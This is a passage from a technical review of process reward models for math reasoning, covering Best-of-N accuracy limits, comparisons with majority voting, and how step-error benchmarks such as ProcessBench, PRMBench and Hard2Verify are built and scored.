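Zhang and colleagues conclude that most PRMs accept flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and that this inflates their Best-of-N results. That seems right for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, which accepts nearly everything. But a PRM can also fail to locate an error because it flags the wrong step. EurusPRM-Stage2 accepts only 18% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions, so it flags a step in most solutions. Its low detection rate is probably due more to these false alarms than to accepting flawed solutions.

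Mang and colleagues tested a newer PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, on the simpler task of telling whether a solution with a correct answer had any flaws. Its F1 was 0.38, even at its best cut-off. A 4-billion-parameter language model prompted with a list of common flaws reached 0.55, and a model they trained to apply a marking scheme for each problem reached 0.69.

Best-of-N mainly rewards the ability to recognise wrong answers, and experiments by Yeadon and colleagues show that this can be quite separate from the ability to find flawed reasoning. They prompted eight language models to look for errors in solutions, with and without the certified right answer. Providing the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points. For flawed solutions with right answers, it brought no sign of improvement (the estimated change was −8 points, with a 95% interval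 from −20 to +3). When the researchers presented a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the certified one, the share of the same solutions that seven of the models flagged fell by 66 points.

A PRM that misses errors in solutions with right answers is less likely to reject those answers. This may help explain why Best-of-8 and ProcessBench rank the Qwen team's label sources in opposite order. On flawed solutions with right answers, the PRMs trained on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels located 22.2%, 26.2% and 38.2% of the errors, respectively. On Best-of-8, the Monte Carlo PRM ranked first and the human-label PRM last.

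However, the results for individual problem sets suggest that this isn't the main cause. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels by an average of 1.0 point over seven sets, but about 70% of that lead came from Minerva Math. On OlympiadBench, where flawed solutions with right answers are common and tolerance should help most, the PRM trained on human labels scored slightly higher, 44.0% to 43.6%. The two abilities also don't have to conflict, since the released Qwen PRMs beat the other PRMs in the table on both tests.

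### How false acceptance limits accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues prove that false acceptance can limit Best-of-N no matter how many solutions the policy model generates. In their simplified setting, a share p of solutions is good. The reward model accepts a bad solution with probability a and rejects a good one with probability b. Best-of-N picks at random among the accepted solutions, or among all solutions if the reward model accepts none.

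The proof takes three steps:

1. The reward model accepts a share $q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$ of all solutions.
2. Among the accepted solutions, a share $p(1-b)/q$ is good.
3. The chance that it accepts none of N solutions is $(1-q)^N$, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of good solutions among those it accepts.

If the reward model never rejects a good solution, this limit is

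$$\lim_{N\to\infty}P_N=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

With p = 0.4 and a = 0.3, the limit is 0.4/0.58, or about 0.69. If the reward model instead makes only false rejections, everything it accepts is good, and accuracy approaches 1. The table gives the accuracy for several values of N when p = 0.4:

| Errors | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance of 0.3 | 40% | 57% | 67% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
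| False rejection of 0.3 | 40% | 57% | 78% | 94% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 58% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The last row matters because real PRMs make both kinds of error. Agrawal and colleagues say that false rejections only slow the approach to the limit, but this holds only when there are no false acceptances. When there are, false rejections lower the limit too. The odds that the chosen solution is good are, in the limit,

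$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-b}{a}$$

Halving false acceptance from 0.3 to 0.15 doubles these odds, while eliminating a false-rejection rate of 0.3 multiplies them by 1.43. So it still makes sense to concentrate on false acceptance, particularly on hard problems. If only 2% of solutions are good and the false-acceptance rate is 0.3, the limit is about 6%, even with no false rejections.

The theorem depends on several assumptions that may not hold in practice.

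Actual PRMs give graded rather than binary scores, so a larger N in best-of-N selection acts like a stricter cut-off, and accuracy depends on which solutions score highest. As N grows, accuracy can approach 100% if those solutions are all correct, but it can fall if a few of them are wrong. Suppose 40% of solutions are correct and score 0.9, 1% are wrong but score 0.95, and the rest are wrong and score 0.2. Best-of-8 then picks a correct solution about 91% of the time, but best-of-64 does so only about 53% of the time, because a sample of 64 is much more likely to include a wrong solution that scores 0.95.

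The limit on selection accuracy assumes independent samples that all have the same probability p of being correct and the same false-acceptance rate a. Solutions to one problem may be independent draws from the policy model, but p varies greatly between problems. If p is 0.8 on half the problems and 0 on the rest, the average is still 0.4, but with a = 0.3 the limit is about 47% rather than 69%. The false-acceptance rate also varies, since a policy model may repeat a mistake that the PRM always misses.

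The assumption that N is large is the least troublesome one here. In the worked example, accuracy is already within a tenth of a point of its limit at N = 8. Getting that close takes a larger N when the reward model accepts very few solutions.

The theorem also leaves open what "good" means. If a good solution is one with sound reasoning, then Best-of-N accuracy, which checks only answers, isn't the quantity that the theorem limits. Suppose 30% of solutions are sound, 10% are flawed but have the right answer, and 60% have wrong answers. Two reward models both accept every sound solution and 30% of those with wrong answers, but only one accepts the flawed solutions with right answers:

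| Reward model | Reported accuracy in the limit | Chosen solutions that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects flawed solutions with right answers | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accepts them | 69.0% | 51.7% |

When a reward model accepts a flawed solution, reported accuracy falls if the final answer is wrong and rises if it is right. A reward model can therefore score higher on Best-of-N while choosing fewer sound solutions.

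Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRISM training method, which reduces false acceptance, also improved answer selection. Their experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the team added up the PRM's scores for each final answer instead of taking the single highest-scoring solution.

### Comparing with a majority vote

Comparing a Best-of-N result with a majority vote shows whether the PRM selects better than simply counting answers. The Qwen team's earliest PRMs reached 65.5% with hard Monte Carlo labels, 64.4% with soft ones and 64.9% with human labels, all below the 66.2% from majority voting.

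Voting is hard to beat because it uses all N solutions, and the correct ones share the same final answer while the errors are often spread across several. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so one wrong solution that the reward model scores too highly can determine the result.

The released Qwen PRMs do better, but their advantage depends on the policy model and on N:

| Policy model and N | Majority voting | 7B PRM | 72B PRM | pass@N |
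|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, N = 8 | 66.2% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| 72B, N = 8 | 70.2% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 77.5% |
| 7B, N = 64 (other problem sets) | 56.3% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 76.3% |

With the 72B policy model, the 7B PRM scored below majority voting. The whole deficit came from the multiple-choice questions in MMLU STEM, where the PRM scored 76.4% and voting 84.9%. Averaged over the other six sets, the PRM was ahead by 1.0 point. Zhang and colleagues take the deficit as a sign that a small PRM has difficulty supervising a much larger policy model, but the type of problem seems to matter at least as much as the size of the policy model.

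The results with 64 solutions also depend heavily on one problem set. The 7B PRM beat voting on four of six sets but was ten points behind on AMC23, which is enough to explain its lower average. On OlympiadBench, its lead shrank from 3.2 points with eight solutions to 0.3 points with 64, whereas Lightman and colleagues had found that their PRM's lead over voting grew as N increased. A developer therefore can't assume that a lead at one N will hold at another.

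PRMs have also done poorly at selecting among solutions from policy models that reason at length. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen et al., 2025) used the released 72B Qwen PRM to choose among 8 to 64 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on competition problems. The PRM gave little or no benefit and often did worse than voting. One likely reason is that the policy models were better than the PRM at finding errors. When prompted to find errors in ProcessBench, they reached F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7, against the PRM's 78.3.

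Letting the models score their own solutions improved accuracy, particularly when they sampled more solutions. But on difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were correct. By Bayes' theorem, precision is low when correct solutions are rare, even if the models accept only a moderate share of the incorrect ones.

A PRM that selects worse answers than majority voting may still be useful for weighting the votes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced ImplicitPRM, reports that two versions of the model did not beat majority voting until their scores were used to weight the votes. With newer policy models, the gain can be small. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) used the released 7B Qwen PRM to weight votes among 64 solutions, with two policy models on three problem sets. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.5 points in four of the six comparisons,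 stayed the same in one and fell by 0.7 points in the other. A small scorer that read the policy model's internal states raised accuracy in all six, by an average of 3.3 points.

The method of turning a model's judgements into a choice also affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model, to choose among eight solutions from the 7B policy model. Selecting the solution with the largest share of steps the model marked correct gave 65.3% accuracy, below majority voting. A knockout tournament in which the model compared solutions in pairs gave 67.6%, the same as the released 7B PRM.

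### When the answer is all that matters

Some users need only a correct final answer. For them, a flawed solution that reaches it is a success, so Best-of-N directly measures how well a PRM meets their needs. Agrawal and colleagues similarly argue that developers should judge PRMs by their effect on search and training, since higher average step accuracy may not improve either. Many of the flaws are also harmless to users who need only the answer. In the classification by Mang and colleagues, the most common type was failing to check a condition that happened to hold, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

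This defence works only if the test resembles how the PRM will be used. A result from choosing among eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter policy model is weak evidence about choosing among 64 by a much stronger one. If the policy model or the PRM has memorised answers to a public problem set, it may also do worse on new problems. And the defence doesn't apply to a student who wants to learn from the solution, or to a developer who wants to reward individual steps in training.

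### Controls

Several additions make a Best-of-N result easier to interpret:

- **Majority voting and pass@N.** With both figures, a reader can work out how much of the available improvement the PRM achieved. The released 72B Qwen PRM closed 36% of the gap between voting and pass@8 with the 7B policy model, but only 7% with the 72B one. A score-weighted vote is a useful further comparison.
- **Several policy models.** Jia and colleagues used Mistral, Llama and Qwen models to write solutions to the same 500 MATH problems. The main comparison in *SCAN* used only one policy model, so it can't show whether the ranking of PRMs would change with another.
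- **Several values of N.** These show whether extra solutions help the PRM or give it more chances to choose a convincing wrong one. The solutions for each N should come from the same pool. In the Qwen team's results, majority voting on Minerva Math was 6.6 points lower with 64 solutions than with eight, so those two runs probably differed in more than N.
- **A step-level test.** Jia and colleagues and the *SCAN* team both report ProcessBench results beside Best-of-N. This would expose the answer recogniser in the earlier example, which finds none of the errors in solutions ending in 14.
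- **A check of the chosen solutions.** Mang and colleagues count a problem as solved only if at least one solution has both a right answer and sound reasoning. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, this cut the result for a model trained on final answers from 57.9% to 26.7%. Applied to Best-of-N, the same rule would require checking only one solution per problem. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker, which reached an F1 of 0.90 against expert labels.

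## Building and reading a benchmark of step errors

Reading every solution that a PRM selects still leaves most of its step scores untested. Testing them directly requires solutions whose errors have already been located. How a team produces these solutions affects which models do well.

### How Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took their problems from four public test sets, so a model may have been trained on them. Most of the problems also have a short final answer, and a model that can produce the correct answer can identify a wrong solution without checking its steps. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted only 10.3% of ProcessBench questions as open-ended.

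Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. About 69% come from Qwen models, which may help the Qwen team's PRMs, whose training data also includes solutions by Qwen models. The errors may also be easier to catch than those of stronger models. When Pandit and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 check one another's solutions, all three found errors most easily in those by the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.

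Before annotation, Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks from the ProcessBench solutions and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide the text into paragraphs again, so that each step would be a complete thought. The model also changed the wording in under 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed. The labels fit the new text because annotators read that version. But a PRM in use has to score whatever steps the policy model writes, so it may perform worse on raw output than on ProcessBench.

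The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. They only had to find errors, not solve the problems, but they still hesitated when unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them the reference solutions and answers. This made the work easier, but annotators who know an answer is wrong also know there is an error to find, and they may read a solution with the right answer less critically. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in language models. A reference solution could also make a valid but unusual method look wrong, although the team told annotators to verify each step regardless.

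Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three had named the same step or three had found no error. If no three of the five agreed, as in a 2–2–1 split, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of all solutions. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained. Its last column gives an estimate of an average annotator's F1 score against the final labels.

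| Problem set | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, error-free solutions | Average annotator's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 94 |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 92 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 90 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 88 |

The estimate comes from the annotators' votes. Of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 47.8% needed three annotators, 25.6% needed four and 26.6% needed five. The average annotator therefore chose the final label 47.8 + 0.75 × 25.6 + 0.6 × 26.6 = 83% of the time. The figure is 94% for error-free solutions, and the harmonic mean of the two is 88. This somewhat overstates the annotators' accuracy, since their own votes helped decide the label.

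The agreement figures also leave out the discarded solutions. With those included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of the solutions they read. ProcessBench therefore contains the clearer cases, and a model would probably do worse on a random sample. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from particularly hard problems and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

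ProcessBench labels only the earliest error in each solution, which avoids arguments about whether valid algebra that starts from a false equation counts as correct. But it ignores a PRM's scores for all later steps, even if they are random. A PRM that flags the step right next to the error also gets no more credit than one that misses the error entirely.

### Reading the F1 score

With *a* for accuracy on flawed solutions and *c* for accuracy on error-free ones, the F1 score is

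$$F_1=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

The table applies this to four models on OlympiadBench. The first is the Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, and the others are general language models prompted to find errors.

| Model | Errors located | Error-free solutions accepted | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B on Math-Shepherd data | 7.4% | 93.8% | 50.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 22.4% | 10.9% | 16.7 | 14.7 |
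| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 35.1% | 69.9% | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 31.0% | 94.1% | 62.6 | 46.7 |

The ordinary average gives the first model 50.6, about what it would get by accepting every solution. Its F1 of 13.7 better reflects how few errors it finds, and a developer who used it to filter solutions would keep most of the bad ones. Qwen2-7B-Instruct has almost the same F1, but it wrongly flags nearly nine in ten sound solutions, which the developer would then throw away. The two Llama models have the same F1, but one raises false alarms on 30% of sound solutions and the other on 6%. A paper should therefore report both accuracies next to the F1 score.

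An F1 score of 50 is also much better than chance on this task. Suppose a model accepts half of all solutions at random and, in the other half, marks one of nine steps at random as the error. It would accept 50% of error-free solutions but locate only about 6% of errors, for an F1 of about 10.

A prompted model's score can also depend on how many verdicts the tester samples. Zheng and colleagues sampled eight from each open model and took the most common one. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, averaged 71.5 this way, but 49.1 when it gave a single verdict by always choosing the most likely next token. A PRM usually scores a solution in a single pass, so a comparison between PRMs and prompted models should state how much computation each one used.

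### Choosing the cut-off

Most of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested classify steps as correct or incorrect, which gives them a natural cut-off. The two Skywork PRMs output a number with no obvious dividing line, so the team chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and used it for all four parts.

Choosing the cut-off on GSM8K slightly favours the Skywork models on that set, because the same solutions were used to choose and test it. It seems to have hurt them on the harder sets. The team also chose the best cut-off for each part separately, as an upper bound. Skywork-7B then accepted 48.1% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions instead of 31.9%, and located slightly more errors. Its average F1 over the four parts rose from 42.1 to 43.9, and the smaller Skywork model's rose from 36.4 to 38.6.

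Solution length may be part of the reason, because a PRM has more chances to reject a correct step in a longer solution. Error-free solutions average about five steps in GSM8K and nine in OlympiadBench, so a cut-off that works for GSM8K can be too strict for OlympiadBench.

Choosing the cut-off on the test itself inflates a model's score, for the same reason that choosing the aggregation rule there does. Pandit and colleagues tried 17 cut-offs for each PRM on 100 responses from their own 200-response benchmark, and they note that results could vary considerably with the cut-off.

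The simplest remedy is again to choose the cut-off on separate data, in this case labelled solutions of similar length and difficulty. If there are none, a tester can choose the cut-off on half of the benchmark, test on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. Publishing both accuracies at several cut-offs also helps readers see whether one PRM is better or only stricter.

### Inserting errors instead of finding them

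Expert annotation is slow, and it covers only the errors that the policy models happened to make. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels, including 165 error-free cases that test whether a PRM accepts different valid solutions to a problem.

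One of the original problems is |x − 3| = 5, which has the solutions 8 and −2. GPT-4o changed the equation to (√(x − 3))² = 5 and wrote a solution that treats the two equations as equivalent. It therefore keeps −2, although the square root requires x to be at least 3. This is a plausible mistake. In another case, the written solution correctly converts a currency amount to $1,250, then changes the answer to $12,500 after "a closer look". It is less clear how often a policy model would make that kind of change unprompted.

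Inserting errors takes little work and yields hundreds of examples of each kind, including kinds that are rare in ordinary solutions. But the mix of errors reflects the designers' categories rather than the mistakes policy models make. The edits may also differ in style from the surrounding text, which could give a PRM a clue that real errors lack. Pandit and colleagues raise both concerns. Some labels are also unreliable. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged the inserted error correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them.

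*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) relied even more on language models. A fine-tuned Qwen model wrote the solutions and labelled each step with one of six reasoning patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts or verifying a result. GPT-4o checked the solutions and inserted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro then kept only the 2,995 cases in which it judged that the error was present and of the intended kind. On a sample, volunteers agreed with 93.3% of its decisions. However, the benchmark was also used to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter removed errors that Gemini couldn't recognise even when told what to look for, which may have made the test easier for Gemini.

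Scoring each reasoning pattern separately reveals differences that a single overall score would hide. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored close to 80 on errors in combining conclusions, but only about 60 on errors in breaking a problem into parts. It also tended to flag errors later than they occurred, while the Math-Shepherd PRM tended to flag them too early. Li and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of the less common reasoning patterns.

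### What the PRMBench score rewards

PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench use PRMScore, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. Unlike the F1 in ProcessBench, each of these combines recall (the share of such steps that the model recognises) with precision (the share of its verdicts of that kind that are right).

This is how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM can score 65.5 on PRMBench while accepting 95.4% of correct steps but catching only 30.6% of wrong ones. Take 1,000 steps with the same mix as the benchmark, about 841 correct and 159 wrong:

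| | Actually correct | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PRM accepts | 802 | 110 |
| PRM rejects | 39 | 49 |

Of the 912 steps the Qwen PRM accepts, 88% are correct. With the 95.4% recall, that gives an F1 of 91.5 for correct steps. Of the 88 steps it rejects, 56% are wrong, which with the 30.6% recall gives an F1 of 39.4 for wrong steps. The PRMScore is the average of the two, 65.5. The F1 for correct steps is high mainly because most steps are correct. A PRM that accepted every step would get 91 for correct steps and 0 for wrong ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. The ProcessBench formula would give that PRM a score of 0. It would give the Qwen PRM 46, based on its accuracies of 95.4% on correct steps and 30.6% on wrong ones.

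The same arithmetic gives a score of about 43 for a PRM that judges each step by a coin toss. Song and colleagues give random guessing a score of 50 and conclude that some PRMs do worse than chance. Math-Shepherd, the lowest-scoring PRM they tested, scored 47.0, above 43 but barely better than accepting everything.

Agrawal and colleagues list newer models whose overall scores are equally hard to interpret. ThinkPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning, catches 50.9% of wrong steps and accepts 83.3% of correct ones. Its PRMScore is 64.3, slightly below the Qwen PRM's, even though it catches far more errors. Whether it is the better model depends on how much its false alarms matter, which can't be determined from any single score.

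The Qwen PRM's catch rate is low partly because of what PRMBench counts as an error. Two of its nine categories are redundant steps and circular reasoning. In one example, a solution checks a multiplication it has already done and gets the same result, and PRMBench labels the check as an error. The Qwen PRM catches only 3.5% of redundant steps, but its developers trained it to judge correctness, and a redundant step can be correct. It catches 43.3% of steps that contradict established facts, and about 38% of all errors outside the redundancy and circular reasoning categories. The 38% figure is still poor, but it is a better estimate of how often the model catches genuine mistakes.

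PRMBench and ProcessBench rank PRMs in a similar order, but the gaps between scores differ greatly. Skywork-7B is 31 points behind the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on ProcessBench (42.1 to 73.5) but only 0.4 points behind on PRMBench (65.1 to 65.5). One reason is that PRMBench scores individual steps, while ProcessBench scores whole solutions. On PRMBench, Skywork-7B accepts 88.5% of correct steps and the Qwen PRM accepts 95.4%. If mistakes are independent, Skywork-7B would accept about 33% of correct nine-step solutions at these rates, and the Qwen PRM about 65%. A PRM that rejects few correct steps can therefore still reject most correct solutions.

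The Skywork figures also show that results can depend heavily on the evaluation set-up. In a separate analysis of bias in the same paper, Skywork-7B accepts only 30.1% of correct steps, catches 79.7% of wrong ones and scores 36.2. A different cut-off would produce this kind of change, though Song and colleagues don't explain the difference. On Socratic-PRMBench, which uses their evaluation software, Skywork-7B again rejects most steps, accepting 22.7% of the correct ones. Anyone comparing published PRMScores should therefore first check the accuracies on correct and wrong steps.

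Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench with Best-of-8, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. The correlation was −0.05 for seven PRMs on two problem sets, which they present as evidence that the two tests measure different things. It was 0.28 in their fuller results, which cover thirteen PRMs and four problem sets. The thirteen PRMs' average Best-of-8 accuracies range from 82.6% to 84.4%, too close together for their order to mean much, so neither correlation is strong evidence.

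### Labelling the steps after the first error

Pandit and colleagues again used natural errors, but with harder problems and stronger models. They took 80 problems from olympiads and similar competitions published in 2024 or later. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, mostly proofs, and divided them into steps. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. An annotator took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution, and three rounds of review followed.

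The annotators labelled every step. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate justification or depended on an earlier error, even if its own algebra was valid. If a proof overlooked a case, no particular step contained the error, so they marked the conclusion as wrong.

The benchmarks would label the last three steps of the wrong solution to the fraction problem differently:

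| Benchmark | Step 3: 5x = 6x − 7 | Step 4: 0 = x − 7 | Step 5: the numerator is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Hard2Verify | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| PRMBench | Wrong | Depends on GPT-4o | Depends on GPT-4o |

When GPT-4o inserts an error into a PRMBench solution, it also lists which steps are wrong. It evidently doesn't count every step after the error, because it lists only 2.1 wrong steps on average. The solutions average 13.4 steps and the first error comes at step 7.8 on average, so about six or seven steps would be wrong under the Hard2Verify rule.

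The rule matters because most wrong steps in Hard2Verify aren't first errors. Its 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, or about five per solution. A PRM that flags exactly the first error in each flawed solution and accepts every other step would get a perfect score on the ProcessBench task. On Hard2Verify's step-by-step task, it would catch only 20% of the wrong steps, for an F1 of 34. Many PRMs are likely to behave a little like this, since their developers dropped the steps after the first error from the training data. A tester can correct for this behavior by counting every step after the first flagged one as wrong.

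Other PRMs already judge steps by the standard behind the Hard2Verify labels. The PRM from Jia and colleagues judges the whole solution so far, so it should give low scores to steps 4 and 5 in the example. A PRM that judges whether each step follows from the previous one should instead give step 4 a high score.

### Why 78.3 became 37.3

Hard2Verify also includes the ProcessBench task of finding the first error in a solution. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where it located 28% of the first errors and accepted 56% of the error-free solutions.

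The model flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions, but usually not the first wrong one. It also flagged a step in 44% of the sound solutions, so many of the flags on flawed solutions may have been false alarms.

We can't attribute the fall to any single cause. The problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, most of the tasks are proofs, and the grading standard is stricter. An experienced annotator might reject a step because it applies a theorem without checking its conditions, but training a PRM mainly on problems with short answers does little to teach it to do the same. To separate these effects, researchers could ask annotators to grade ProcessBench solutions by the stricter standard, or to label which Hard2Verify steps are false and which are only poorly justified.

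The PRM's score is also imprecise. Its percentages imply that it was tested on 100 solutions, only 18 of them sound, while those of the prompted models imply that they were tested on all 200. If Pandit and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same 100 solutions, the PRM's score is also slightly inflated. Still, these problems are far too small to explain a drop of 41 points.

The PRM has some ability to locate errors in these proofs, although Pandit and colleagues describe its result as significantly worse than random guessing. They put chance at 50%, which is the right baseline for deciding whether a single step is correct. For finding the first error among about nine steps, chance is closer to 10%.

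Many of the prompted language models failed more uniformly. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 here, because it accepted almost every solution. Weaker models generally caught fewer wrong steps and approved nearly all the correct ones. Pandit and colleagues closely examined two olympiad solutions in which an open model approved a general claim proved at only one point and a case analysis that left out a case.

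The wording of the task made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first wrong step, and 75.7 when asked to judge every step, with the first step it judged wrong taken as its answer. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6, so neither way of asking is best for every model. Longer reasoning also helped. On the step-by-step task, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest.

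### When a solution repairs its own error

Suppose the solution to the fraction problem notices its mistake:

| Step | Text | Wrong when written? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | No | Yes |
| 2 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | No | Yes |
| 3 | Expanding, 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7. | Yes | No |
| 4 | But 7/14 isn't 2/5. The bracket gives 6x − 14. | No | Yes |
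| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. | No | Yes |

By the definition that Zheng and colleagues use, step 3 is the first error, so the correct prediction is step 3. But step 4 fixes the problem and the final argument is sound, so a teacher might well give the solution full marks. Whether a PRM gets credit for flagging step 3 or for accepting the whole solution therefore depends on whether the benchmark counts corrected mistakes as errors.

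The question rarely arises in ProcessBench because its solutions come from models that seldom reflect at length. Hard2Verify avoids much of it by telling the models to return only a finished proof. If a repaired error appeared there, steps 4 and 5 could still count as correct because they don't depend on the mistake, but the whole solution would count as wrong because it contains a wrong step. Socratic-PRMBench includes 215 solutions with failed verification, in which a check overlooks an error or replaces it with another, but it has no category for successful repairs. PRMBench penalises some checks simply for being redundant.

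Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main text. They propose removing retracted steps before scoring, which would turn the example into a four-step solution with no error. This suits a developer deciding whether to accept the answer, but not someone running a search, who has to decide after step 3 whether to continue, before knowing that the error will be corrected.

A benchmark for reflective models could serve both purposes by recording the last two columns of the table separately. Testers could then measure whether a PRM detects an error when it appears, and whether its scores recover after the solution retracts the error. The second measurement needs care with PRMs that score the partial solution as a whole, since their scores may stay low after any error, even a retracted one. Recording the columns separately would also require more annotation, because annotators have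 to trace which later steps depend on each mistake, and a long solution may abandon several approaches before settling on one.

### Which benchmarks still separate strong models

The table lists the highest scores from the benchmarks' own papers and from Zhang and colleagues' tests of the Qwen PRMs. The human figure for ProcessBench is the average of the four estimates from annotators' votes.

| Benchmark | Best PRM | Best prompted language model | People |
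|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 78.3 (Qwen, 72B) | 87.9 (o1-mini) | About 91 |
| PRMBench | 68.2 (Qwen, 72B) | 68.8 (o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking) | 83.8 |
| Socratic-PRMBench | 68.0 (Qwen, 7B) | 75.7 (o3-mini) | Not measured |
| Hard2Verify, first error | 37.3 (Qwen, 72B) | 75.7 (GPT-5) | Not measured |

These scores date from 2024 and 2025, and the language models in particular are well behind current ones. PRM results from 2026 are close to the older figures. The planning data from Pisano and Navigli brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to 73.6 on ProcessBench, and PRISM brought it to 68.0 on PRMBench. Both scores are a little below those the larger Qwen PRM had already reached.

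ProcessBench still separates PRMs well, since their scores range from below 30 to 78. It has much less room to separate strong reasoning models. By the end of 2024, o1-mini was within about three points of the estimated score of an average annotator, and within one point on GSM8K. A model can score higher than that estimate because the labels follow the majority of several experts, which is more reliable than any one of them. But as a model gets closer to the top, more of its remaining "mistakes" are likely to be on solutions where the experts disagreed. Two strong models that differ by a point or two near the top may therefore differ only in how often they match the majority.

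Hard2Verify separates these models better. When asked directly for the first error, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 16.4 and GPT-5 scores 69.7. However, the full set has only 42 sound solutions, so the benchmark can distinguish a weak checker from a strong one more reliably than it can rank two strong ones.

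## Comparing reward models fairly: matched training, data overlap and sampling error

One PRM can score higher than another because it was trained on better labels, but also because it had a stronger base model, was trained on different solutions or had already seen the test problems, or simply by chance. The base model alone can make a large difference. Pisano and Navigli trained two PRMs on PRM800K with the same objective. The one built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached an F1 of 60.6 on ProcessBench, and the one built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 46.9. That gap is larger than the ten-point gap between two PRMs that the Qwen team trained from the same base model, one on human labels and the other on a judge's labels.

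### Same solutions, different labels

Lightman and colleagues trained their large PRM and their large ORM on different solutions. Most of the PRM's labels came from ten rounds in which another PRM, retrained between rounds, selected convincing wrong solutions for labeling. Only 13% of the solutions from these rounds were correct, so an ORM trained on them would have had few correct examples. The researchers instead trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, which made its training set about ten times as large as the PRM's.

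In this experiment, OpenAI's best PRM picked answers better than its best ORM, but the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from labelling steps and how much from choosing solutions with convincing mistakes to label. The choice of solutions probably mattered, because in a later simulation the researchers estimated that one label on a solution selected this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

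Their smaller experiment kept the solutions fixed. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small policy model and trained three reward models on the same solutions, each with a different kind of label. For the fraction problem, where the right answer is 14 and the policy model expands the bracket wrongly in step 3, the labels would ideally be as follows:

| Labels | Solution ending in 7 | Flawed solution ending in 14 |
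|---|---|---|
| Step labels from the large PRM | Steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 wrong | Steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 wrong |
| One label per solution from the large PRM | Wrong | Wrong |
| One label per solution from the final answer | Wrong | Correct |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the benefit of knowing where the error is, and comparing the last two isolates the harm from rewarding flawed solutions with right answers. The researchers averaged over three training runs and found both effects in this setting. When the reward models chose among 500 solutions, step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the large PRM's whole-solution labels worked better than checking final answers.

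This experiment is much better evidence for step labels than the large-scale result, but it has limits. A large PRM supplied the labels, so the experiment shows how much a small model gains from another model's step labels, not from annotators' labels. The researchers treated a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. The test also checked only final answers.

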